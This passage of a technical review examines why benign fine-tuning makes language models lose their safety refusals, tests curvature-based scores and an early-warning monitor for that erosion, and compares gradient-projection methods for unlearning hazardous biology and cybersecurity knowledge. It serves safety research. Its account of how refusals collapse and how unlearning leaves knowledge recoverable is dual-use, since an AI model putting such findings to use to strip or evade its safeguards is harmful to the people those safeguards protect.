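A two-weight model shows how this happens. The safety loss is still 50s², the task loss is −u + su, and both weights start at 0. The initial task gradient is (0, −1), so training changes only u at first. But the slope of the task loss in s equals u, so as u grows, training also pushes s down.

| Training time | Safety loss | Cosine between safety and task gradients |
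|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | −0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.36 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. If the task gradient had a component along s from the beginning, doubling the time would multiply the damage by only about four. Because the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, the model appears safe at first and then appears to fail suddenly. Springer and colleagues suggest that this growth explains the abrupt collapses seen in practice.

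In this example, a second measurement at time 0.2 would have revealed the problem, because the cosine is already −0.19 while the safety loss is still only 0.02. Springer and colleagues criticise first-order defences in general, but their argument mainly counts against a single early measurement or a fixed set of protected directions. They accept that a continually updated projection could keep up.

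The mathematics is also less conclusive than the word "inevitable" suggests. If the initial gradient is only nearly perpendicular, the small overlap causes movement proportional to t, which at first outweighs the t² movement. The lower bound on the damage also has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved, and therefore as t³. At small t this is larger than t⁴, so the two theorems together don't establish the fourth-power law without a further assumption. The results also hold only near the starting weights, in models that meet the third condition.

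Their experiments test other parts of the theory. To check whether sensitivity is low-rank, they computed gradients for 100 safe answers, compressed each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some concentration was bound to appear with only 100 gradients, but the steep decline in curvature across those 100 directions is more informative.

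They then computed an Overlap Score, ΔᵀFΔ, for models fine-tuned on seven datasets, and had another model rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B's rating rose from 1.11 to 1.77 after training on dialogue summaries, 3.65 after bad medical advice and 4.51 after openly harmful examples. The Overlap Score was generally higher for the datasets that made models more harmful. It failed to predict the effect of one subset of Alpaca, which raised the rating to 3.70 although its Overlap Score did not clearly differ from those of the harmless datasets.

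The score had no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix computed beforehand less reliable. The LoRA results also weaken their claim that degradation is unavoidable, because two of the three harmless datasets left Llama's rating at 1.10, no worse than before. Springer and colleagues did not measure how damage changed with training time or estimate γ, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

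### Refusals that fail while knowledge remains

Guo and colleagues tested the conflict explanation more directly. They used two published methods to score how much each Alpaca example conflicts with safety. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples that each method scored as conflicting least and, for comparison, on 100 random examples. Besides the standard model, they tested versions with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the standard model gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of the harmful requests, and the other two gave none.

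| Model | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples all break safety to a comparable degree, though they give no attack rates for the high-conflict subsets. "Comparable" is also too strong for the low-conflict and random examples, because Method 1 lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 9 to 29 points. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but choosing low-conflict data did not come close to preserving refusals. The lowest-scoring Alpaca examples are low-conflict only relative to the others, and may still conflict with safety to some extent.

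Their alternative is a routing account, in which a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining and safety training only teaches it to route those representations to a refusal. Under this account, benign fine-tuning breaks the route but leaves the knowledge in place. This fits well with the idea of shallow alignment and would explain why refusals fail so much faster than other abilities.

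The difference in speed between safety loss and capability loss is clearer in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama. With 256 safety examples, Qwen's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72.4%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0 to 70.9. Llama's MMLU score fell substantially, from 66.5 to 52.5. In a separate run, both models had learned to answer science questions, and the same kind of fine-tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy on these from 96.1% to 91.4% and Llama's from 90.9% to 77.4%.

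Before the extra safety training, the strongest direction in each block of weights accounted on average for 49% of the Fisher curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. Safety training then reduced the largest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, this curvature rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to this rise, which they say makes the path to refusal more fragile.

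The rise in curvature could just as easily be a result of the drop in refusals as its cause. Curvature was measured with the empirical Fisher matrix, using written refusals as the answers, and that matrix grows when refusals become less likely. A model that had just stopped refusing would therefore show higher curvature whatever the reason. The location of the rise is more informative, because curvature in the middle layers kept falling. A general loss of confidence in refusals wouldn't explain that by itself. The concentration of curvature in one direction may also partly reflect how similar refusals are to one another.

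Guo and colleagues then applied the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer, to see which first token the model would produce if it stopped there. The signal for refusal survived benign fine-tuning, since the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher.

Next they copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. A large effect was almost inevitable, because only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after the final layer. Copying earlier layers' activations had a smaller effect, which is more informative. The damaged model's later layers evidently turned a state that would have led to refusal back towards compliance.

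After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. A model that had lost its ability to recognise harm would probably need more. Starting each reply with an apology reduced one model's rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9%, but this is weak evidence that a safety mechanism survived, since refusal openings also work on models with no safety training.

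Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They computed each model's loss on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across six models, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary instructions. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanism structurally intact. However, a correlation doesn't change if every loss falls by the same amount, so a model that had become uniformly more likely to produce harmful text could still have a correlation close to 1.

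If curvature is behind the collapse, limiting sharpness or movement should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and ASAM, a variant of SAM, on the models with 256 safety examples:

| Fine-tuning method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 85.7% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| ASAM | 77.6% | 67.3% | 18.7% | 52.1% |
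| LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 0.1% | 21.2% |

ASAM, which targets sharpness directly, gave Llama little protection. LoRA protected both models much better, but its protection weakened as the training data grew. We would expect roughly this pattern if damage depends on the total distance the weights move in sensitive directions, although LoRA also used a different learning rate and batch size.

### A small test of early warning

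If refusals erode gradually inside a model before its behaviour changes, a monitor might detect the erosion in time. In a small test of this idea, described on an online forum, an independent researcher trained a tiny transformer to do an ordinary task and to refuse certain inputs, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task. A monitor tracked the model's activations along a refusal direction, the gradient lengths, and an ordinary and a Fisher-weighted cosine. The researcher preregistered the prediction that the monitor would raise an alert before either behaviour failed.

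The alert failed for the ordinary task because it came at step 60, after accuracy had dropped below 90% within the first 20 steps. It succeeded for refusals in all three runs, where they collapsed at steps 210, 300 and 2,000. It also succeeded in three further runs with a different fine-tuning task, where refusals collapsed at steps 160, 260 and 1,200.

But the alert came at step 60 in all six of these runs, so its timing didn't indicate how long the refusals would last. In a control with a separate vocabulary, the monitor also raised an alert in two runs where refusals never collapsed. The researcher counted these as false alarms, although the model's preference for refusing had dropped by about 36%. The alert combined several signals, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighting by curvature helped. It is also weak evidence about models of ordinary size, because it used one tiny model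 and three nearly identical runs per condition.

### Adding curvature to the score

The Fisher matrix suggests a replacement for the cosine that needs no large matrix. Take the gradient q of each safety example separately, along with a proposed weight change Δ, and compute

curvature score = average of (q · Δ)² / ( |Δ|² × average of |q|² )

This is a weighted average of the squared cosines between Δ and the individual safety gradients, whereas the ordinary score uses the cosine between Δ and the average of those gradients. If two safety examples have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is zero and the ordinary cosine is undefined, but the curvature score for Δ = (1, 1) is 0.5. A random update would score about 1/n on average, where n is the number of weights. Multiplying the score by n divides it by this random average and gives Peng and colleagues' α, with Fisher curvature in place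 of the Hessian. Without the denominator, half the average of (q · Δ)² estimates the damage.

This takes little compute, since 100 safety examples need only 100 backward passes. The model itself should generate the answers where possible, to avoid the problem with the empirical Fisher matrix. The score has no sign, like the share of a gradient that lies in a span, so it should supplement the ordinary inner product.

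A harder problem is that Springer and colleagues present the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk in advance, but compute it from Δ, the weight change after fine-tuning has finished. By then a developer can test the model directly with harmful prompts. Before training, the best available estimate of Δ is a multiple of the task gradient, which leaves out the bending that their theory describes.

Some of the bending may be affordable to measure. Springer and colleagues call the required curvature calculation prohibitively expensive, and that is true of the full matrix K. The theory needs only the product Kg, which one extra gradient supplies:

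K g ≈ [ g(θ + εg) − g(θ) ] / ε

where ε is a small number. Putting Kg in place of Δ in the average of (q · Δ)² would then estimate how strongly the task bends towards the sensitive directions. Rounding errors and batch noise could easily swamp the difference between two nearly equal gradients, so this is a suggestion to test and not an established method.

Using curvature to steer training takes more memory, because the method has to store the curvature in some form. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed example of this approach.

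Ikram and colleagues edit facts stored in a language model while confining each update to directions where the loss on general abilities has little curvature. The full curvature matrix for one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. They approximate it with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals at its outputs, with about 34 million entries between them. This approximation covers both the forward and backward halves of the problem that Peng and colleagues describe.

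Once the curvature had been computed, 3,000 edits took six minutes on a single GPU, and general abilities fell by less than 1% on average. The method subtracts the linear term from its measure of damage so that the curvature remains well defined when the model is not at a minimum. As a result, it doesn't count any harm through that term. The tests covered edits to facts but not the erosion of refusals.

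Bach and colleagues did work on refusals, in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, they raised the loss on harmful answers by moving the weights along

Δ = H_retain⁻¹ g_harmful

where H_retain is the curvature of the loss on the data to keep and g_harmful is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions where retained abilities are sensitive. To make this affordable, they restricted it to LoRA weights and approximated the inverse from a short history of gradients. Unsafe answers fell to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 8.1% and 3.4% for SaLoRA, a method that shields safety features during fine-tuning. This shows that curvature can help in repairing a model, which is a different matter from predicting the damage.

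Substitutes that need less compute depart further from the theory. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats computing the Hessian as infeasible at this scale and instead protects the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which concerns models that screen other models' inputs and outputs, weights safety directions by what it calls Fisher information. These weights are average squared activations, which measure how active a direction is, not how much the output depends on it.

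Even exact curvature describes the loss only near the starting weights. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied how far from the starting weights such local measurements remain useful, using language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They nudged the weights in a few directions, measured how each language model's preference for the correct answer to each protected fact changed, and built a linear model of those changes. Its predictions for new nudges correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to validate the linear model.

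Adding a curvature term would extend the range over which the score can predict, but that range would still be limited. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can have the same derivatives near the start, up to any chosen order, and still behave differently further away. The range also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the responses stayed proportional to the size of the nudge throughout the run, but under Adam they were no longer proportional after about ten steps.

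They had more success with the modest goal of identifying facts that a run was unlikely to erase. Their bound on the probability of forgetting allows for changes in the responses during training, and covers only facts whose safety margin exceeds those changes. It held in all 112 test conditions. A simpler version that ignored the changes covered more facts but failed in 14 conditions. To apply the same approach to refusals, one would measure the score repeatedly during a trial run and trust it only for prompts where the model's margin of refusal exceeds the drift in those measurements.

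## Measuring hazardous knowledge with forget and retain gradients

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and not just train the model to refuse requests for it, has to use unlearning. The relevant conflict is then between the forget gradient and the retain gradient. The developer needs to know whether this conflict indicates how much legitimate biology or security knowledge the model will also lose.

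### What WMDP measures

Most tests of unlearning hazardous knowledge use WMDP, an expert-written multiple-choice benchmark by Li and colleagues that comes with forget sets of text for some of its domains. Zhou and colleagues used a version with 3,668 questions, fewer than the 4,157 that Li and colleagues describe. Xiao and colleagues left out chemistry because its forget set is not public.

In a typical experiment, the researcher trains a model on the forget set with an unlearning loss, usually alongside a retain loss on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researcher then tests the model on the WMDP questions and on MMLU, which measures general ability. Guessing gives about 25% on both tests, so the ideal result is a WMDP score near 25% and an unchanged MMLU score. If both scores are near 25%, the model has probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and the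 result is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge in particular.

MMLU is a coarse check because it averages scores across 57 subjects. If a model fell from 60% to chance on virology and one other biology subject, its equally weighted average would drop by only 1.2 points, but the loss would matter to a vaccine researcher. Lee and colleagues' RMU copy showed such a loss on ordinary virology questions.

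The most informative test therefore uses legitimate knowledge close to the hazardous material. Few people doubt that a model could forget how to enhance a virus and still do algebra, but it is much less clear whether it could still explain how viruses enter cells. Wikitext has the same weakness as MMLU, because so little of it concerns either subject.

### Five ways to reduce forget–retain conflict

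Let g_r be the gradient of the retain loss and g_f the gradient of the unlearning objective. Training moves against both, so a negative inner product means conflict. The simplest method adds them with weights α and γ:

step = −η (α g_r + γ g_f)

With gradient ascent as the unlearning loss, this is called GradDiff. The methods below all change this step or the loss behind it.

**Projecting off individual retain gradients.** Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, designed OrthoGrad for developers who have only a small retain set. A step that helps one retained example and harms another can leave their average loss unchanged, so an average gradient may hide the harm. OrthoGrad computes a gradient for each of the k examples in a retain batch, turns these into perpendicular directions q₁, …, q_k of length 1, and removes them all from the forget gradient:

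g_f′ = g_f − Σ (g_f · q_i) q_i

step = −η [ α ḡ_r + (1 − α) g_f′ ]

Here ḡ_r is the average retain gradient. To first order, the forget part of the step changes none of the k losses. This protection covers only the examples in the current batch, and the method was designed for image classifiers and speech recognition, so its results don't directly concern hazardous text.

Zhou and colleagues' method, GU, projects the optimiser's step to account for how Adam rescales each weight's update. Suppose the forget gradient is g_f = (3, 1), the retain gradient is g_r = (−1, 2), and Adam multiplies the first weight's step by 1 and the second's by 0.1. An ordinary projection changes g_f to (2.8, 1.4), which is perpendicular to g_r. Adam then turns this into (2.8, 0.14), whose inner product with g_r is −2.52, so the two conflict again.

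GU rescales both gradients first, to (3, 0.1) and (−1, 0.2). It then subtracts the multiple of the rescaled retain gradient that makes the result perpendicular to the original g_r. The result is (1, 0.5), which has no first-order effect on the retain loss. With several retain gradients, the rule is

step = −ρ [ P⊥ (M g_f) + M g_r ]

where ρ is the step size, M holds Adam's multipliers, and P⊥ removes everything in the span of the rescaled retain gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove that the retain loss falls if the step is small enough and the retain gradient isn't zero. They report that the method adds less than 3% to training time.

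**Penalising overlap.** Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, add a penalty to the loss:

L_UNO = L_retain + β cos²(g_f, g_r)

step = −η ∇L_UNO

The gradient of the penalty depends on how the forget and retain gradients change with the weights, so each step uses curvature information. No term in the objective directly raises the forget loss, and when β is zero, the method only continues training on the retain set.

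Mandal and Gottwald tested UNO on image generators, then measured how quickly the unlearned models relearned the deleted images. On handwritten digits, relearning was slower than for a model retrained only on the retain set. On faces it was faster, which suggests that the deleted information was still in the weights. Perpendicular gradients therefore don't prove that information has been deleted. Training a model to have a low cosine also makes the cosine less useful as a diagnostic, because the training may have changed the angle without separating the knowledge.

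**Encouraging agreement.** Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, first take a trial step on the retain loss and then evaluate the unlearning objective at the new weights:

θ′ = θ − α g_r

minimise L_retain(θ) + L_unlearn(θ′)

step = −η ∇[ L_retain(θ) + L_unlearn(θ′) ]

To first order, L_unlearn(θ′) equals L_unlearn(θ) − α (g_f · g_r). The method therefore steers training towards weights where a step on the retain loss also lowers the unlearning loss, whereas UNO penalises agreement between the two gradients as much as conflict.

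On image classifiers, Patel and Qiu's method kept the two gradients more aligned than an ordinary sum of the losses did, but the final models were not always better. When they removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, their model differed from one retrained without them by an average of 0.89 points across four measures, compared with 1.62 for the next best method. When they removed 50%, the gap was 2.62, while SalUn, an older method, had a smaller gap of 2.18.

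**Giving retention priority.** Xiao and colleagues treat retention as the main task. When the gradients conflict, their version of PCGrad projects only the forget gradient, and does so separately in each module of the network. With g_f′ for the projected gradient, the rule is

step = −η (α g_r + γ g_f′)

They also introduce SAGO, which chooses between the two gradients weight by weight:

step for weight i = −η α g_r,i if g_f,i and g_r,i have opposite signs

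step for weight i = −η γ g_f,i otherwise

With g_f = (3, 1), g_r = (−1, 2) and both weights set to 1, PCGrad moves against (1.8, 3.4) and SAGO moves against (−1, 1). SAGO's direction is closer to the retain gradient, with a cosine of 0.95 compared with 0.58 for PCGrad. But its inner product with g_f is −2, so this step undoes some of the forgetting.

Xiao and colleagues say they prove that SAGO aligns better with the retain gradient than PCGrad when both weights are 1, but there are counterexamples. If g_f = (3, 1) and g_r = (1, 3), no signs conflict, so SAGO uses g_f alone, and its update has a cosine of 0.60 with g_r. PCGrad uses the sum, (4, 4), which has a cosine of 0.89. SAGO did align better on average in their experiments, so the claim may still describe typical training.

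### How much forgetting survives

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, for 100 steps on the WMDP forget sets and Wikitext. They tried three unlearning losses and tuned the settings so that the methods reached similar levels of forgetting before comparing MMLU scores.

| Method | Biology: WMDP | Biology: MMLU | Cybersecurity: WMDP | Cybersecurity: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
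| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent, plain sum | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Gradient ascent, PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| NPO, plain sum | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| NPO, PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 |
| NPO, SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 |
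| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 |

SAGO preserved nearly all the forgetting. The original model scored 39 points above guessing on hazardous biology, and SAGO with SimNPO removed 36 of those points while lowering MMLU by 2.4. In cybersecurity, SAGO with gradient ascent removed 18 of the 19 points above guessing and lowered MMLU by only 0.1. Judging by these two tests, hazardous knowledge is highly separable from general ability in this model.

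The results are weaker evidence that reducing conflict caused the improvement. Two of the plain sums for biology reduced the model's MMLU score to chance level, so they clearly put too much weight on forgetting. A smaller weight might have kept most of the MMLU score while leaving the WMDP score only slightly higher. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the gradients matters more than rebalancing the losses, but testing that would require running plain sums at many weights and plotting the results, as Xin and colleagues did for translation.

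A fairer comparison is with RMU, which reached 28.0 on hazardous biology with an MMLU score of 50.1. SAGO with SimNPO reduced the biology score about as much, and its MMLU score was seven points higher. Projecting the gradient separately in each module also helped a little. With gradient ascent on biology, the MMLU score was 53.0, compared with 51.0 when Xiao and colleagues projected the whole gradient at once. We would expect this if averaging over the whole network hides some of the conflict.

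On the cybersecurity questions, Zhou and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off when they added GU to several unlearning losses. They also used Zephyr-7B-beta, which scored 44.5 on WMDP and 58.5 on MMLU in their tests. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

| Unlearning loss | WMDP without GU | WMDP with GU | MMLU without GU | MMLU with GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 24.2 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 49.4 |
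| NPO | 34.6 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 | 41.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| WGA | 24.6 | 38.2 | 25.5 | 55.0 |

Adding GU to WGA restored almost 30 points of MMLU but kept less than a third of the drop in hazardous accuracy. The drop under WGA alone may not have been real forgetting, since the model scored at about chance on both tests. Adding GU to NPO raised MMLU by one point but reduced forgetting by two.

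Zhou and colleagues also report that GU lowers SimNPO's accuracy on hazardous questions by 0.36%. This is a relative change, from 41.92% to 41.77%, or about three questions. SimNPO alone had removed barely any hazardous knowledge.

The GradDiff row is the most informative. GU slightly improved both scores, but the model still lost 9.1 points of MMLU, compared with 10.7 without GU. About 85% of the drop remained after GU removed the forget gradient's first-order interference with the sampled retain data, so conflict with these retain gradients accounts for only a small part of it. The rest may have come from retain data that didn't represent what MMLU tests, from curvature, or from approximations in the projection.

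The two studies also differ in their baselines. Plain GradDiff left MMLU at 55.6 in Xiao and colleagues' experiment and 47.7 in Zhou and colleagues', with nearly the same WMDP score in both. This eight-point gap is larger than most of the cybersecurity gains from projection, so the training settings probably matter at least as much as the method.

### The cost to neighbouring knowledge

Both studies summarise retention on WMDP with a single MMLU average, so we don't know how much knowledge of general biology and defensive security the models lost. The closest substitute is Xiao and colleagues' experiment on real-world entities with the RWKU benchmark. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 50 famous people at once, using Wikipedia passages about other famous people as the retain set. They then asked the model about the forgotten people and closely related subjects, and scored how much of each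 correct answer appeared in its reply.

| Method | Forgotten people | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent, plain sum | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient ascent, PCGrad | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO, plain sum | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO, PCGrad | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO, SAGO | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO, plain sum | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 13.3 | 53.5 |
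| SimNPO, SAGO | 12.9 | 56.9 |

The method that best preserved neighbouring knowledge still lost a third of it. Gradient ascent with PCGrad removed the most target knowledge but kept less than a quarter of the neighbouring score. Projection clearly helped, but the losses were still far larger than in the cybersecurity results, where forgetting seemed to cause almost no loss of other knowledge.

These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge relative to WMDP, because writing an answer from memory is harder than picking it from four options. Facts about famous people may also be stored differently from the mechanisms of viral infection. Still, a developer should not take a small drop in MMLU score as evidence that the model has kept its general knowledge of virology.

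### Conflict along singular directions

A single cosine for a weight matrix can also hide conflict in some of its directions. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for it by splitting the combined gradient of each matrix into singular components:

G_f + G_r = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each u_i and v_i is a direction of length 1, and the singular value σ_i is the size of the component. The forget–retain alignment of a component is

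a(v_i) = cosine between G_f v_i and G_r v_i

They then consider a step along one component only, −η σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, and prove that it can't improve both objectives if three conditions hold:

1. Both losses are smooth, meaning that their slopes change no faster than fixed rates β_f and β_r.
2. The alignment is below −(shorter length / longer length), where the lengths are those of G_f v_i and G_r v_i.
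3. The step size η is below both 2|f_i| / (β_f σ_i) and 2|r_i| / (β_r σ_i), where f_i and r_i are the slopes of the two losses along u_i v_iᵀ.

Suppose G_f v_i = (4, 0) and G_r v_i = (−2, 1). Their lengths are 4 and 2.24, so the retain loss, which has the shorter vector, gets worse if the alignment is below −0.56. The alignment here is −0.89, and a small step along this component lowers the unlearning objective by about 8η and raises the retain loss by about 3η.

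The second condition cannot hold when the two vectors have equal lengths, because their alignment would have to be below −1. The proposition is therefore about one gradient outweighing the other, just as a step on a summed loss can raise the loss with the shorter gradient.

It also doesn't show that the two objectives are incompatible. In the example, replacing σ_i u_i with (1, 3) gives a step that lowers the unlearning objective by about 4η and the retain loss by about η. Bai and colleagues' proof covers only a step along the chosen singular component, although they informally summarize it as showing that any update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

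Their method, SSU, drops the components with the smallest singular values. A component can be small because two strong gradients nearly cancel, and they prove that this implies negative alignment. If σ_i is at most ρ times the combined length of G_f v_i and G_r v_i, with ρ below 0.71, then

a(v_i) ≤ 2ρ² − 1

When ρ is 0.3, for example, the alignment is at most −0.82. This sign of conflict takes little compute to obtain, because SSU needs only the combined gradient.

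However, negative alignment alone doesn't satisfy the second condition. If both vectors have length 1 and their alignment is −0.9, the singular value is only 0.45, but a small step along the component still improves both objectives slightly. SSU may therefore discard some directions that would have helped.

Bai and colleagues tested SSU on a language model using TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, rather than hazardous knowledge. They added it to the best existing method for each of two kinds of unlearning and had the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The average of their utility and forgetting scores, which run from 0 to 1, rose in five of the six cases. The mean gain was 0.0125. In the sixth case, forgetting improved but utility fell from 0.752 to 0.728. They say the theory explains the trade-off but doesn't fully predict final performance. That seems right, since the experiments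 don't test whether more strongly opposed components cause more damage.

### Whether the initial conflict predicts the final cost

Xiao and colleagues recorded cosines during unlearning, which allows a rough check. The cosines are averages over 100 steps on the cybersecurity data. The MMLU scores come from the gradient-ascent runs.

| Method | Forget and retain gradients | Combined and forget gradients | Combined and retain gradients | Final MMLU |
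|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (GradDiff) | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 55.6 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 58.5 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 59.7 |

PCGrad had the strongest gradient conflict but did less damage than the plain sum. The final MMLU score follows the last cosine much better, which makes sense because the combined gradient is closer to what the optimiser uses. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just three runs. An average over the whole run can also be misleading because it mixes steps from before and after the damage.

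The initial score can't explain any of these differences, because all three runs started with the same gradients and differed only in how they combined them. It couldn't separate gradient ascent from NPO for the same reason.

The initial score might still predict how much general capability a model loses when a fixed method removes a particular body of knowledge. Biology and cybersecurity would be a natural first comparison, because plain GradDiff lowered MMLU by 34.7 points on biology and 4.2 on cybersecurity. If the score is useful, the initial conflict should have been much stronger for biology. But Xiao and colleagues report cosines only for cybersecurity, and two domains would be too few to establish a pattern anyway.

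None of the unlearning studies discussed here shows that initial conflict predicts how much other knowledge a model loses. A direct test would use the same model and unlearning method for a few dozen subjects, such as astronomy, contract law and virology. For each subject, the researcher would measure the initial conflict with a neighbouring subject, unlearn to the same level of forgetting, and record how much the model's performance on the neighbouring subject fell. A strong correlation across subjects would give developers a reason to trust the conflict score before unlearning hazardous biology.

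### Repeated requests

A score that predicted how much utility a model loses from one deletion might still underestimate the loss from several. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) split ten fictional authors from TOFU into five deletion requests and unlearned them one request at a time. With gradient ascent, the utility of a Llama model with about a billion weights fell from 0.599 to 0.524 after the first request and to 0.159 after the fifth.

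Their method, COP, keeps later updates away from the activations that earlier forget sets produced:

G′ = G (I − V Vᵀ)

Here G is the gradient of a weight matrix on the combined forget and retain losses, and the columns of V are the main directions of those earlier activations. With COP, utility after the fifth request was 0.461. Some of this gain came from weaker forgetting, because the model still reproduced 63% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, compared with 30% without COP. For NPO, COP improved both utility and forgetting, raising final utility from 0.496 to 0.532 and lowering the share of reproduced tokens from 63% to 56%.

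COP has nothing to protect on the first request, so almost all of its benefit comes later. This suggests that much of the final damage came from interference between successive deletions, which a forget–retain score taken before the first deletion doesn't measure. The experiments used a single random seed and did not involve hazardous knowledge. Still, a developer who removes biology now and cybersecurity later would be wise to measure the conflict again before the second deletion, with the first forget set included.

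## Separating shared from specific directions in hazardous knowledge

A forget gradient reflects both the hazardous facts and what they share with ordinary text, such as phrasing and general subject matter. If the shared part causes most of the damage to the model's general capabilities, a developer could remove it and unlearn with only the rest. One group of researchers has tried this with three successive methods, called MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect.

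### Filtering weight by weight

MUDMAN decides separately for each weight. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, let an unlearning update change a weight only where its sign matches the retain gradient. With g_f and g_r as before, the rule is

step for weight i = −η g_f,i if g_f,i and g_r,i have the same sign

step for weight i = 0 otherwise

With g_f = (3, 1) and g_r = (−1, 2), the sign rule leaves (0, 1). Its inner product with g_r is 2, so the step lowers the retain loss as well as the unlearning objective. Projection would leave (2.8, 1.4), as before. But the sign rule slows forgetting, because at the same learning rate its step makes only 10% of the unmodified step's progress on the unlearning objective, while the projected step makes 98%. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, an online post about the work, reports that projection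 helped but the sign rule worked better.

The signs of the unlearning and retain gradients agreed for about half of the weights, as they would for two unrelated gradients. The sign of a single entry is often mostly noise, so it probably helped that MUDMAN used a running average of retain gradients instead of the gradient from one batch. MUDMAN also takes its unlearning gradient from a copy of the model trained on the forget set, where the unwanted knowledge stays active, and rescales that gradient to a constant length.

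The team tested three small models, the largest with about a billion weights, and compared methods after further training on the forget text. They report that MUDMAN outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%, and that the sign rule accounted for most of the gain. The team removed TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison, so the full version of TAR might have done better. The results on hazardous biology questions were weaker. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers called the drop in accuracy "underwhelming", partly because the forget text had little overlap with the questions.

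These experiments also can't show what happened to closely related knowledge. The team allowed MMLU accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, but excluded all the biology and health questions from that measurement.

### Why damage runs along rows and columns

Each weight's gradient is an incoming activation times a returning error signal. If a lists a token's activations and g lists its error signals, called output gradients, the gradient for the whole matrix is a sum over tokens:

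G = Σ g aᵀ

If a = (1, 4) and g = (2, −1) for a single token, the rows of G are (2, 8) and (−1, −4). Each entry in the second column is four times the entry beside it because the second activation is four times the first. An activation that is strong in all biology text therefore affects a whole column, and a common output gradient affects a whole row.

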